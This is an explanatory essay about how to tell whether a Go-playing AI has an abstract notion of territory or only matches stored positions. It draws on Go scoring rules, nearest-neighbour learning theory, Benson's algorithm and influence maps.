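# Nearest examples or abstract concepts: how to tell whether a learned system has a notion of territory in Go

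## Territory in Go, and why strong play does not prove a notion of it

A system that learns from examples can handle a new case in two ways. It can find the stored example that most resembles the new case and repeat its answer, or it can apply a concept general enough to settle cases unlike any of the examples. For instance, a person who has memorised a short list of primes can say that 13 is prime, but they need to know what a prime is to work out that 1,009 is one too. Neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most current AI, turn examples into millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell which method a given network uses simply by reading those numbers.

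The board game Go is a good place to study whether a learned system has an abstract concept, because the game's central concept, territory, can be defined in a few lines. In March 2016 a program built by the AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, but playing that well does not prove that a program has a notion of territory.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns putting stones on the points of a grid, that is, on the crossings of its lines. The standard board has 19 lines each way. A stone stays where it is until someone captures it. Two points are adjacent when a single step along a line joins them, so diagonal neighbours do not count. Stones of one colour that connect through adjacent points form a group, which lives or dies as a unit. (Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, call it a chain.)

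An empty point next to a stone is a liberty, and the stones of a group share their liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. In the version of the rules that Tromp and Taylor give in *The game of Go*, a move first removes enemy stones left without liberties, then any of the mover's own stones that have none. A stone played where it has no liberties therefore survives if it captures enemy stones.

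That order of events explains why eyes matter. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Suppose White has surrounded a black group from outside and the group's only remaining liberty is a one-point eye. When White plays there, the black group has no liberties left and is captured. If the group has two separate eyes, White can fill only one per turn, and a stone there has no liberties and captures nothing, because the other eye still gives the black group a liberty. A group with two eyes is therefore alive for good unless its owner fills one of them. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it, even if it is still on the board, and much of the skill in Go is telling living groups from dead ones many moves before any capture.

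A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. No move may recreate an earlier position, which stops games from repeating endlessly. An empty point *reaches* a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. A player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. The players may also agree to give White a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second.

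Go programs commonly learn under these Tromp-Taylor rules. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list the scoring method among the few pieces of Go knowledge that DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero.

### A finished game on a small board

Here is a final position on a 5x5 board, with B for a black stone, W for a white one and a dot for an empty point.

```
1 2 3 4 5
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
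. . B W .
. . B W .
```

The black wall in column 3 runs from edge to edge, so a path of empty points starting in column 1 or 2 can reach only black stones. All ten points in those columns are therefore Black's territory. The five empty points in column 5 reach only white stones, so they are White's territory. Black has 5 stones and 10 points of territory, White has 5 stones and 5 points of territory, and Black wins 15 to 10 before komi.

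Suppose Black now has one extra stone on the middle point of column 5. The stone is dead, since White can capture it whatever Black does, but the scoring rule ignores this. If both players passed now, the four empty points left in the column would reach both black and white stones and count for neither player, making the score 16 to 5. White should first capture the stone by playing above and below it. Column 5 then holds two white stones and three empty points, and White's score is back to 10.

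Human players usually skip this tidying up and agree on which stones are dead. KataGo, a strong open-source program, can also skip some of it in its training games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, changed the rules of those games so that a player need not capture stones inside an area that an algorithm can prove would stay safe even if the opponent played any number of moves in a row.

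The stray stone shows why territory is harder to determine than the scoring rule suggests. After the last move, tracing paths is enough. Earlier in the game, territory means the empty points that a player has securely surrounded, and whether they are secure depends on which groups will live. A program choosing its eightieth move has to account for this in some way.

### How a Go network learns

The training can start from human games or from nothing. For AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in a later version, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, took 30 million positions from an online Go server and adjusted a network step by step so that the move the human expert had played became more probable. On positions held back from training, the network then predicted the expert's move 57.0 per cent of the time. Games against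 earlier versions of itself made it stronger still. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, began with a network of random numbers, had it play 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and trained it to minimise

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's forecast of z. π is the set of move preferences produced by a search, and p is the network's own set. The last term only keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, small. No term measures territory directly. Territory affects only z, because the scoring rule decides who won.

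Such training produces a policy and a value. For a given position, the policy is a probability for every legal move, and the value is a single number estimating who will win. AlphaGo had a separate network for each, while AlphaGo Zero, as DeepMind (2017) explains, has one network that produces both. KataGo's network also produces an ownership map, a number for each point of the board indicating which player is likely to hold it at the end. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the ownership outputs serve only to speed up training and play no part in choosing moves, though they look very much like a notion of territory.

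Search adds lookahead. The program follows a line of promising moves until it arrives at a position it has not examined, gets the network's verdict on it, and uses that verdict to update its opinion of every move along the line. Then it starts again from the top. Where the line branches, KataGo takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average verdict on the positions behind that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) counts how often the search has tried it, and N is the total over all the alternatives. The second part of the sum favours moves that the policy rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them, so that the verdicts gradually take over. The number of positions a program examines before it moves is its number of visits. Search makes an enormous difference: AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 on the Elo scale with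 it and 3,055 without, on a scale where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins three games in four. Still, the bare network, simply playing its most probable move, came within 100 points of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion with the help of search.

### Winning without a notion of territory

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list territory among the Go concepts that the program discovered from first principles. They base this on its games. After 3 hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after 19 hours they judged that its play showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. This seems a fair description of the moves, but we cannot tell from it whether anything inside the network represents territory, because training rewarded the network only for matching moves and predicting winners.

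There is a decent argument that the network would learn a notion of territory anyway. The winner depends entirely on who owns which points, so a network that worked out ownership could forecast the winner very well. But each game gives the network little information to learn from. When it loses because it misjudged one corner, as Wu points out, a bare win or loss leaves it to "guess" which part of the board was to blame. He therefore also trained KataGo to predict ownership. The extra target kept making learning more efficient even in networks close to professional strength, which would be a little surprising if training on wins and losses had already taught them who owned each point. I think this is suggestive at most, since a network can have a concept and still benefit from more training on it.

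Older programs show that stronger play does not require a richer concept of territory. GnuGo, which experts wrote by hand from the 1980s on, had separate code for influence, invasions and the endgame, and explicit labels for groups that no attack could kill. It played at about the 25th percentile of casual players, according to the essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025). The programs that overtook it judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with more or less random moves and counting how often each side won. They reached the 90th percentile with no concept of territory beyond the final count. They also tended to steer towards large, simple territories. The essay attributes this to random play giving more reliable estimates in such positions, though a spectator might well have taken it for a feeling for territory.

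In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have listed in advance every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

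Each of the 25 points on a 5x5 Go board is black, white or empty, which allows 3²⁵ arrangements, about 847 billion. A table could store the correct owner of every point for each arrangement. It would give the correct score for every 5x5 position, including 15 to 10 for the position above. But nothing in the table would correspond to a path or an enclosure, and it could not score a 6x6 board.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. Someone might amend that claim to require that an intelligent system also avoid such a combinatorial explosion. Block answers that anyone who does so has conceded his point, because the amendment sets a condition on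 how the machine works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a different reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, without appealing to its inner processes.

Storage limits matter more for actual Go programs than for Block's purpose. A 19x19 board allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, roughly 10¹⁷², and no network can store them all, so a program that plays well in new positions must be doing something other than exact lookup. It may still lack a concept of territory. Block himself mentions a hybrid that needs less storage, combining a modest store of conversations with tricks for handling the rest. Correct answers can therefore be evidence of a concept only on cases the system cannot have stored, and whether they are depends on how far those cases lie from the stored ones.

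When Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, and the network had memorised the results. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Testing on new positions can therefore expose memorisation. It is much less useful for detecting a system that judges positions by their resemblance to stored examples, because new positions from the same sort of game resemble the old ones and the system may do well on them too.

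Such a system, called a nearest-neighbour system, gives the stored answer of the case or cases most similar to the new one, according to a similarity measure. An abstraction is a representation that keeps what matters to a concept and drops the rest, so that it applies to cases unlike the stored ones. In ordinary games, a nearest-neighbour system and a system that uses an abstraction may give the same answers for almost every position. Telling them apart requires testing positions on which they should disagree, examining the network's internal states, or searching for positions that the network gets wrong.

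## A Go player that looks up the most similar stored position

The simplest nearest-neighbour system for Go stores boards with their correct scores. It needs essentially no training, since adding an example only means storing another board and its score.

The system reads a new 5x5 board from left to right and top to bottom and lists each of the 25 points as black, white or empty. It compares this list with every stored list and counts the places where the two differ. That count, the Hamming distance, is 0 for identical boards and 25 for boards that differ at every point. The system returns the answer stored with the board that has the lowest count. A common variant takes the k closest boards and averages their answers, or returns the most frequent answer if the answers are categories such as "Black wins".

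Suppose the memory holds only the finished position from the previous section, which Black wins by 5. Here it is on the left, with two new boards beside it.

```
stored       gap          shifted
. . B W .    . . B W .    . B W . .
. . B W .    . . B W .    . B W . .
. . B W .    . . . W .    . B W . .
. . B W .    . . B W .    . B W . .
. . B W .    . . B W .    . B W . .
```

The board in the middle lacks one stone of Black's wall. Black would normally plug the gap, but if both players pass, the scoring rule applies to the board as it stands. A path of empty points now leads from the left-hand columns through the gap to a white stone, so neither Black's ten points of territory nor the gap counts for either player. Black has 4 points, White still has 10, and White wins by 6. The distance from the stored board is 1, the smallest possible between two different boards, and the lookup returns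 "Black by 5".

On the right-hand board, both walls stand one column further to the left. Black still holds the left side and White the right, but White's side is now larger and White wins by 5. Three columns differ from the stored board, so the distance is 15, and the ten points that still match are all empty. An empty board would be closer, at distance 10. If the memory contained one, the lookup would pick it and return a score of 0 to 0.

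The player can store an owner for every point instead of a single score. If we copy the stored owners onto the shifted board, which is at distance 15, they are right at 20 of the 25 points. On the board with the gap, which is at distance 1, they are right at only 14, so the similarity measure ranks the two boards in the wrong order.

The lookup often names the wrong winner even when a board differs from the stored one at only one point. Each of the 25 points could be in two other states, so there are 50 such boards. The lookup returns "Black by 5" for all of them, but White wins 20 under the scoring rule. Ten of those 20 have a stray white stone in Black's area. Black could normally capture it before passing, so a Go player might forgive the mistake. On the other ten, Black's wall has a hole or a white stone in it.

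A programmer could improve the measure by hand, for example by comparing the new board with shifted copies of each stored one. This would take care of the shifted walls, though not of the gap. She could also make the measure sensitive to broken walls, but then much of the knowledge about territory would sit in the measure and not in the stored boards. (A system can also learn its measure from data, which matters a good deal for neural networks.)

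### Letting close cases count for more

When the system averages over k boards, the tenth closest has as much influence as the closest. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which he published in 1986 to explain how people sort things into categories, uses every remembered example but gives more influence to the similar ones. Leaving out a term for a person's bias towards one answer, the probability of putting a new item x into category A, when the alternative is B, is

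P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x)).

S_A(x) is the summed similarity of x to all remembered members of A, and S_B(x) is the same for B. The similarity of two items x and y is

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y)), with d(x, y) = (Σ w_m·|x_m − y_m|^r)^(1/r).

The sum runs over the features m of the items, such as size or angle. The weight w_m is the attention a person gives to feature m, and c determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. With r = 1 the formula adds up the differences, and with r = 2 it gives the straight-line distance.

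Suppose each point on the Go board is a feature with equal weight, and two boards have a difference of 1 at each point where they disagree. With r = 1, each additional disagreement multiplies the similarity by the same factor, say one half. Suppose also that the memory contains the stored board, labelled a Black win, and the shifted board, labelled a White win. The new board, the one with the gap, differs from the stored board at 1 point and from the shifted board at 15, so its similarities to them are 1/2 and 1/32,768. The model therefore gives Black a 99.99 per cent probability of winning, although White wins this board by 6.

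In psychology, much of the model's power comes from the attention weights. A person sorting shapes by size can put all the weight on size and ignore angle, and the same memories will then support a different set of categories. Such weights are less useful in Go because a wall can stand anywhere, so no point on the board matters more than the others in every position.

### The case for lookup

A memory of one or two boards is hardly a fair test of this method, which does very well with a large one. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of examples grows, the error rate of the single-nearest-neighbour rule comes to at most twice the lowest rate that any method could achieve with the same information (restated in Mitra 2021, *Fitting Elephants*). That minimum may be above zero, because cases that look identical can turn out differently.

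With enough examples, the nearest stored case is practically identical to the new one. If Black wins 95 per cent of the games that pass through a certain kind of position, the best policy is to predict Black every time, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The lookup instead copies the result of one earlier game, so it is wrong when either that game or the new one is an exception, but not both. This happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent, of cases. For any exception rate p, the error is 2p(1 − p), which is less than 2p. Averaging over more and more neighbours as the memory grows brings the error down towards p.

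If chance plays no part in the answer, the lowest possible error rate is zero, and the lookup's error rate shrinks to zero too. Scoring a finished Go board is such a task, since the same board always has the same score. The theorem therefore guarantees that a system that only compares and copies will approach perfect scoring. On a 5x5 board, however, a lookup using the Hamming distance may need to store nearly all of the 847 billion arrangements to be certain of scoring perfectly.

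Far below that limit, lookup still works wherever the stored cases are dense and close cases have the same answer. Mitra describes a refined version that weights each of the k nearest cases by

log(r_(k+1) / r_i),

where r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest case and r_(k+1) is the distance to the first case left out. The weight grows without limit as r_i approaches zero, so the method reproduces every stored answer exactly, including the mistaken ones. Mitra calls this interpolation, in the sense that the fitted function passes through every training example. One might expect a method that copies its errors so faithfully to do badly on new cases, but for a broad class of functions its accuracy approaches the best possible as the data grow.

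Looking up the most similar example works badly outside the range of the stored examples. Mitra fitted 50 noisy points along the line y = x, with x between 0 and 1. The fitted curve stayed close to the line within that range, except for spikes at the data points, but went flat outside it. A person who had noticed the straight line would have extended it.

### Running out of examples

How many examples count as dense? For a function that varies smoothly, Mitra puts the number needed to reach an error of ε at roughly

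(1/ε)^(1 + d/2α),

where d is the number of dimensions and α describes how smooth the function is. With 10 dimensions, α = 1 and an error of 10 per cent, that is a million examples, which many fields can now supply. With 25 dimensions, one for each point of the small board, it is about 30 trillion, or more examples than there are arrangements of stones. The formula is at best a rough guide here, because a Go score does not vary smoothly. Mitra's answer to such numbers is that real data often have far fewer effective dimensions than they appear to have. Something similar may well hold for Go, where sensible players produce only a tiny part of the possible boards.

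But there are a great many possible boards. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, quote a rough estimate of 10⁴⁰ positions for the 9x9 board alone. For the full board, John Tromp later counted about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions among the 10¹⁷² arrangements. Suppose a lookup system stored the 30 million positions on which Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo and, generously, that each one gave the right answer for every board differing from it at ten points or fewer. Each stored position would then cover about 10²² boards, but together they would cover less than one in 10¹⁴⁰ of all arrangements. Most of the rest would never arise in a game, so this doesn't prove that lookup fails in ordinary play. But it does mean that the nearest stored board to an unusual position may be very different from it.

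More examples also help little if the answer changes too often between similar cases. The classic example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If a system stores seven of the eight three-digit strings with the right answers and is asked about the eighth, 111, the closest stored strings are 011, 101 and 110. Each contains two 1s, so the system answers "even", but 111 is odd. It gets the missing string wrong whichever one we leave out, because changing one digit always changes the parity.

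Weighted sums of similarities can do better than this, but in 2005 Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux proved that they cannot do much better. They considered functions of the form

f(x) = b + Σ α_i·K(x, x_i),

where K is a bell-shaped similarity between the new case x and a stored case x_i. Training may choose each weight α_i freely, and the sign of f(x) gives the answer. To get parity right on all strings of n digits, such a function needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored cases with non-zero weights, half of all the cases there are.

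The proof is short for two digits. Let g, which lies between 0 and 1, be the similarity of two strings that differ in one digit. Strings that differ in both digits then have similarity g². If only 00 has a weight, α, then f is α + b at 00, αg + b at 01 and 10, and αg² + b at 11. The value at 01 and 10 lies between the other two, so no choice of b puts 00 and 11 on one side of zero and 01 and 10 on the other. By symmetry, no other single string works either. If 11 also has the weight α, then f is α(1 + g²) + b at 00 and 11, and 2αg + b at 01 and 10. Since 1 + g² is greater than 2g, a suitable b separates the two pairs. Two stored cases out of four are therefore necessary and sufficient.

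Lookup needs at least about 17 million stored cases for strings of 25 digits, and about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ for strings of 361 digits, the number of points on a full Go board. A child can tell whether a string of any length has an even or odd number of 1s by starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1.

These numbers for parity don't carry over to territory in Go. Of the 50 single-point changes to the 5x5 board, 15 leave the score unchanged because they only add a stone to its owner's own area. But territory, like parity, can depend on a single stone. Consider black walls that run from the top of the board to the bottom with one stone in each row, each at most one column away from the stone above it. No path of empty points can cross such a wall, but removing any one stone opens it. There are 259 of these walls on a 5x5 board and more than five billion on a 19x19 board, even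 without counting the different ways to place white stones. A lookup system needs stored boards close enough to each wall to distinguish whole walls from broken ones.

### Go programs that stored examples

Before neural networks took over, Go programs relied heavily on stored patterns. Bouzy and Cazenave describe this approach, used in the program Goliath, as an early breakthrough in the field. According to *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006), programs matched small local arrangements of stones for purposes including opening moves, life and death, and territory, and people usually wrote the patterns by hand. A pattern could contain "don't care" points, which match anything, or a condition on how many liberties a group has. Such a pattern leaves out some irrelevant details, so it is a step closer to an abstraction than a stored board is.

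Bouzy and Chaslot (2005), in *Bayesian Generation and Integration of K-nearest-neighbor Patterns for 19x19 Go*, automatically collected patterns from professional games. They estimated how often each pattern occurs and how often a professional plays the move it suggests. "K-nearest-neighbor" in the title refers to how they represent a pattern, not to looking up the most similar whole board. They added the patterns to an existing program, Indigo, and measured an average gain of 15 points per game, around twice the usual komi. Indigo was still weak after this. *Backward history of Indigo* lists its rank on a Go server in late 2005 as 17 kyu, not far above a beginner. The program also used hand-written knowledge and random playouts, so we can infer little about the patterns alone from its rank.

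*Learning to Play the Game of Go* (Foulds, 2006) tests lookup more directly. It uses life-and-death problems, in which the player must find a move that saves or kills a group, with 6,600 for training and 4,000 for testing. The system merged each group into a single node before comparing positions, so Black's wall in the example above would be one node whichever column it stood in. For each possible move, it then followed paths of up to six nodes outwards from that point and counted how often each sequence of black, white and empty occurred, which gave just over 400 numbers per move. It stored good and bad moves described in this way. On a new problem, it played the move most likely to be good, judging by the most similar stored moves.

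| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Same rating for every move | 25.15% |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 33.58% |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 47.35% |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 50.78% |
| Random forest, 200 trees | 77.18% |
| Support vector machine, tuned | 79.45% |

Using only the nearest neighbour was barely better than playing the first move on the list. Using ten solved half the problems, but the gains levelled off at about seven. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did far better with the same 400 numbers.

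The support vector machine in the last row also adds up bell-shaped similarities to stored examples, in exactly the form that Bengio and his colleagues analysed, but it learns during training which examples count and how much. It matched the best method in the study, so similarity to stored examples can be a good guide to life and death. Plain lookup probably lacked some way of telling useful examples and features from useless ones. Foulds suspects that most of the 400 numbers were only weakly related to the right answer and that different ones mattered in different situations.

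He then trained the same methods on games between amateur experts on a 9x9 board and had each play 25 games against Wally, a simple pattern-matching program whose author rated it at about 30 kyu, the level of an absolute beginner. None of them won a game. The ten-neighbour version scattered a few stones around the board and then filled it column by column from the bottom left. In the median game two of its stones survived, and it never made a group with two eyes. A support vector machine made such groups in 16 of its 25 games. In some games it built as many as four eyes in one group, although two are enough and the rest waste moves, so it had apparently learned what eye-making moves look like but not what eyes are for.

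### Sums without addition

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where people can add in their heads but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain "a giant lookup table of arithmetical facts", which experts typed in for numbers from zero to a hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator shows an error. Philosophers argue about whether the calculators really add, and experts think it will take a century to build a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

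The table needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and doubling its range would roughly quadruple that. If we turned the calculator into a nearest-neighbour system, it would return the closest stored sum instead of an error. For two hundred plus two hundred, it would find one hundred plus one hundred and answer 200, much as Mitra's curve went flat beyond its last data point. Ordinary written addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Yudkowsky points out that this is possible because numbers have parts. In the table, "thirty-seven" is only a label, but a processor can add two large numbers because each is an ordered row of binary digits.

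The parable also criticizes researchers who propose bigger tables, faster computers, or neural networks that would learn to add without anyone understanding how. Yudkowsky treats all of these as ways to avoid finding out what addition is. This second criticism has held up less well, because nobody understood Go well enough to write down AlphaGo Zero's knowledge by hand, yet training produced that knowledge, in whatever form the network holds it.

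## What a system with a notion of territory would compute

Programmers have written short procedures for computing territory, though nobody could write out by hand everything AlphaGo Zero learned. Some procedures give the exact owner of each point, and others estimate who will own it later.

### Scoring a finished board

The scoring rule can be computed with flood fill, a procedure that many drawing programs use to colour in a shape. A scoring program starts at any empty point and marks it, then marks its empty neighbours, then theirs, until there are none left to mark. It then checks the stones that touch this region. If they are all one colour, the region is that player's territory, and if both colours touch it, it counts for neither. The program repeats this from another unmarked empty point until none remain.

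On the finished 5x5 board from the previous section, a fill that starts in the top left corner marks ten points and touches only black stones. On the board with a gap in Black's wall, the same fill also marks the gap and touches a white stone there, so all eleven points are neutral. Flood fill gets both boards right without storing any examples. It also works on boards of any size, and a 19x19 board takes about 14 times as much work as a 5x5 one.

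### Groups that live even if their owner always passes

Flood fill takes every stone at face value, so it cannot tell whether a territory is secure. This 5x5 position comes from a comment in the source code of GNU Go, which Debian distributes:

```
. B W . W
B B W W .
B . B W W
B B W W .
. B W . W
```

If both players pass, White wins 14 to 11. But the black stone in the centre has only one liberty, the empty point to its left. If White plays there first, she captures the stone, and the score becomes 16 to 9.

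In 1976 David Benson published an algorithm that finds the groups an opponent cannot capture even if their owner passes every turn. For Black it works as follows.

1. List the black groups and the regions between them. A region is a connected area without black stones, though it may contain white ones.
2. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that group. Cross out each group that has fewer than two vital regions.
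3. Cross out each region that touches a crossed-out group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining groups are unconditionally alive.

In the position above, Black has a group of seven stones on the left and a single stone in the centre. There are four regions: the two left-hand corners, the empty point beside the centre stone, and the large area on the right that contains White's stones. The large group has three vital regions, but the centre stone has only one, so we cross out the stone and then the two regions that touch it. The large group still has both corners, so it is unconditionally alive.

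Suppose we add a black stone in the top left corner. The large group now begins with two vital regions, the bottom left corner and the point beside the centre stone, so it survives the first round. But crossing out the centre stone also removes the region beside it. This leaves the large group with only one vital region, so the second round crosses it out too. This result is correct because, if Black keeps passing, White can capture the centre stone and then capture Black's other eight stones by playing in the bottom left corner.

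The algorithm is correct because White can never fill the last empty point of a vital region. Her stones there would have no liberties, so the move would be suicide unless it captured one of the surrounding black groups, and each of those groups still has a liberty in another vital region. Van der Werf (2004) notes in *AI techniques for the game of Go* that the proof requires suicide to be illegal. The Tromp-Taylor rules allow it. He also extends the method from stones to territory. An area is unconditional territory if unconditionally alive stones surround it and the opponent could not build a living group inside, even if the owner never replied.

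Only a small part of the board in a real game meets this standard. *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go* reports that Benson's algorithm could prove only 16.9 per cent of the points safe in the final positions of 31 amateur games, and 13.6 per cent in 27 games by a top professional. Letting the owner answer each attack, and searching for up to 200 seconds per region, raised the figures to 51.3 and 49.5 per cent. The players considered all of these games finished, so when they call territory "secure" they usually mean something weaker than provably safe.

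### Estimating territory during the game

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program to beat a human player, an absolute beginner, according to Bouzy and Cazenave. It relied mainly on an estimate of each stone's influence on the points around it. Black stones start at +50, white stones at −50 and empty points at 0. Then, four times over, every positive point adds 1 to each of its neighbours and every negative point subtracts 1. With one black stone and one white stone on a 5x5 board, the result is:

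```
  4    4    0   -4   -4
  7    8    0   -8   -7
  8   59    0  -59   -8
  7    8    0   -8   -7
  4    4    0   -4   -4
```

With a single black stone on the board, the influence function is positive at nine empty points, although the stone encloses none of them. On the board with the gap in Black's wall, the function is also positive at the gap and the ten points behind it, whereas flood fill gives Black none of these points. If it is Black's turn, the influence function predicts the outcome better, because Black will plug the gap and keep the ten points.

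Bruno Bouzy's *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go* uses two operations from image processing to map territory rather than just influence. The first expands each player's area. A point that is empty or Black's, with no White neighbours, gains 1 for each Black neighbour, and the same rule applies to White with the signs reversed. The second operation shrinks the areas. Each point with a nonzero value moves towards zero by 1 for every neighbour that is empty or belongs to the opponent, and stops at zero.

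GNU Go's *Another approach to Moyos* works through an example with two black stones, each starting at 128, and one empty point between them. After three expansions the map is:

```
 0   0   0   1   0   1   0   0   0
 0   0   2   2   3   2   2   0   0
 0   2   4   6   6   6   4   2   0
 1   2   6 136   8 136   6   2   1
 0   2   4   6   6   6   4   2   0
 0   0   2   2   3   2   2   0   0
 0   0   0   1   0   1   0   0   0
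```

Black now has 35 marked empty points. Seven shrinkings remove all of them except the one between the stones, which keeps its value of 8 because all its neighbours stay positive until the last step. GNU Go counts that point as territory.

Bouzy follows d expansions with d(d − 1) + 1 shrinkings, so that a lone stone in the middle of the board gets no territory. GNU Go normally used five expansions and 21 shrinkings. Fewer shrinkings leave a larger but less secure area. With five expansions and only ten shrinkings, the result is a moyo, a loose framework that can easily become territory if the opponent does nothing about it. The procedure cannot identify dead stones, so GNU Go had to remove them first.

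Bouzy judged his maps by comparing them with human opinion and by entering his program in tournaments. Van der Werf measured their accuracy on 906 games played on the 9x9 board. He defined a point as a player's potential territory if that player controlled it at the end of the game. He also trained a small neural network on other games to predict a point's owner from the stones within five steps of it. He tested each method with and without another small network that predicted which stones were dead. The table shows how often each method picked the eventual winner, averaged over all positions in the games.

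| Method | Without life-and-death predictions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Zobrist's influence | 61.0% | 73.6% |
| Bouzy's map (5 expansions, 21 shrinkings) | 55.5% | 70.2% |
| Bouzy's map, other points to the nearest colour | 63.4% | 73.9% |
| Trained network | 65.1% | 75.5% |

Knowing which stones were dead improved every method by at least ten percentage points, far more than the choice of method did. With that information, a purely linear version of the network did almost as well, at 75.1 per cent. Most of the difficulty in forecasting territory therefore seems to lie in judging life and death, with spreading influence from the living stones being easy by comparison. Van der Werf's classifier was right about 88 per cent of groups over the whole game, about 95 per cent ten moves before the end, and over 99 per cent in final positions.

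The weak result for Bouzy's map on its own is slightly unfair, because the map is meant to show secure territory. We can work out from van der Werf's figures without life-and-death predictions that it assigned 38 per cent of empty points and was right about 93 per cent of those. Zobrist's function assigned 91 per cent and was right about 78 per cent of those.

### What "no notion of territory" can mean

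Territory is exact once a game is over, but during the game it is a forecast that depends partly on who is playing. Van der Werf's labels record the results of games between amateurs, including the effects of their mistakes. Two professionals might have divided the board differently from the same position. We could instead ask who would own each point after perfect play, which has a definite answer in principle. Van der Werf's program Migos was the first to solve the 5x5 game completely, but such a search is infeasible on a full-size board.

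The claim that a program has "no notion of territory" could therefore mean that it cannot score a finished board, cannot tell which areas are safe from attack, cannot forecast who will own which points, or makes such forecasts but they have no effect on its moves. A program can have one of these abilities without another. Flood fill scores every finished board correctly but forecasts poorly, while Zobrist's function forecasts moderately well but gets the score wrong on the board with the gap.

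### Four working criteria

A trained network need not contain any of these procedures to have a concept of territory. We need criteria that do not depend on how it reaches its answers, and I suggest these four:

- Invariance: the answer stays the same under changes that don't matter.
- Sensitivity: the answer changes under small changes that do matter.
- Generality: the answer is also right on boards unlike the stored ones.
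- Use: the system draws on the answer for other judgements, such as whether to invade or to pass.

Rotating or reflecting the board should move each point without changing its owner. If we swap the colours of all the stones, the owners should swap too. Passing such a test is evidence of learning only if the programmer has not guaranteed the result. Van der Werf, for instance, rotated every position to a standard orientation before his network received it.

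The gap in Black's wall tests sensitivity, as does the extra stone in the corner that left Black's large group no longer unconditionally alive. Neither invariance nor sensitivity alone is much evidence of a notion of territory, because a system can be perfectly invariant by always answering "neutral" or perfectly sensitive by giving a different answer for every board.

The imaginary table of all 847 billion 5x5 boards gives the same output when a change to the board leaves territory unaffected and a different output when territory changes. But it has no entries for 6x6 boards, whereas flood fill works on them too. When Van der Werf's network had only the raw stones within five steps of a point, it could be applied to a larger board but could not detect a break in a wall six steps away.

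Raiko (2005), in *Benson's algorithm*, describes a program that meets the criterion of use in a modest way. It runs the algorithm on the current position and never plays in an area it has proved safe. More often, a program must also judge life and death. In an example from GNU Go, stones surround three empty points in a row. Under the rules the stones form two separate groups, because some of them touch only diagonally, but whoever plays on the middle point decides whether both groups live or die. GNU Go treats the two groups as a single unit because their shared fate would otherwise be hard to represent. KataGo's ownership map would not meet the criterion if nothing that affects KataGo's moves used the same information.

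### Whether a concept is more than remembered cases

These criteria leave open what a concept must be made of, a question philosophers have argued about for centuries. John Locke held in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that we form general ideas by leaving out what differs between particular things and keeping what they share. He wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor equilateral nor any other kind, but "all and none of these at once". On this view, a concept of territory would be a representation of enclosure that leaves out where the walls are.

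George Berkeley replied in 1710 that he could not form any such idea, because every triangle he could imagine had particular angles. He argued that a particular triangle can still stand for all triangles, as long as our reasoning doesn't use its particular features. If a proof about a right triangle never uses the right angle, it also holds for triangles without one. Similarly, we can explain flood fill with a single 5x5 board, because nothing in the explanation depends on the wall being in column 3.

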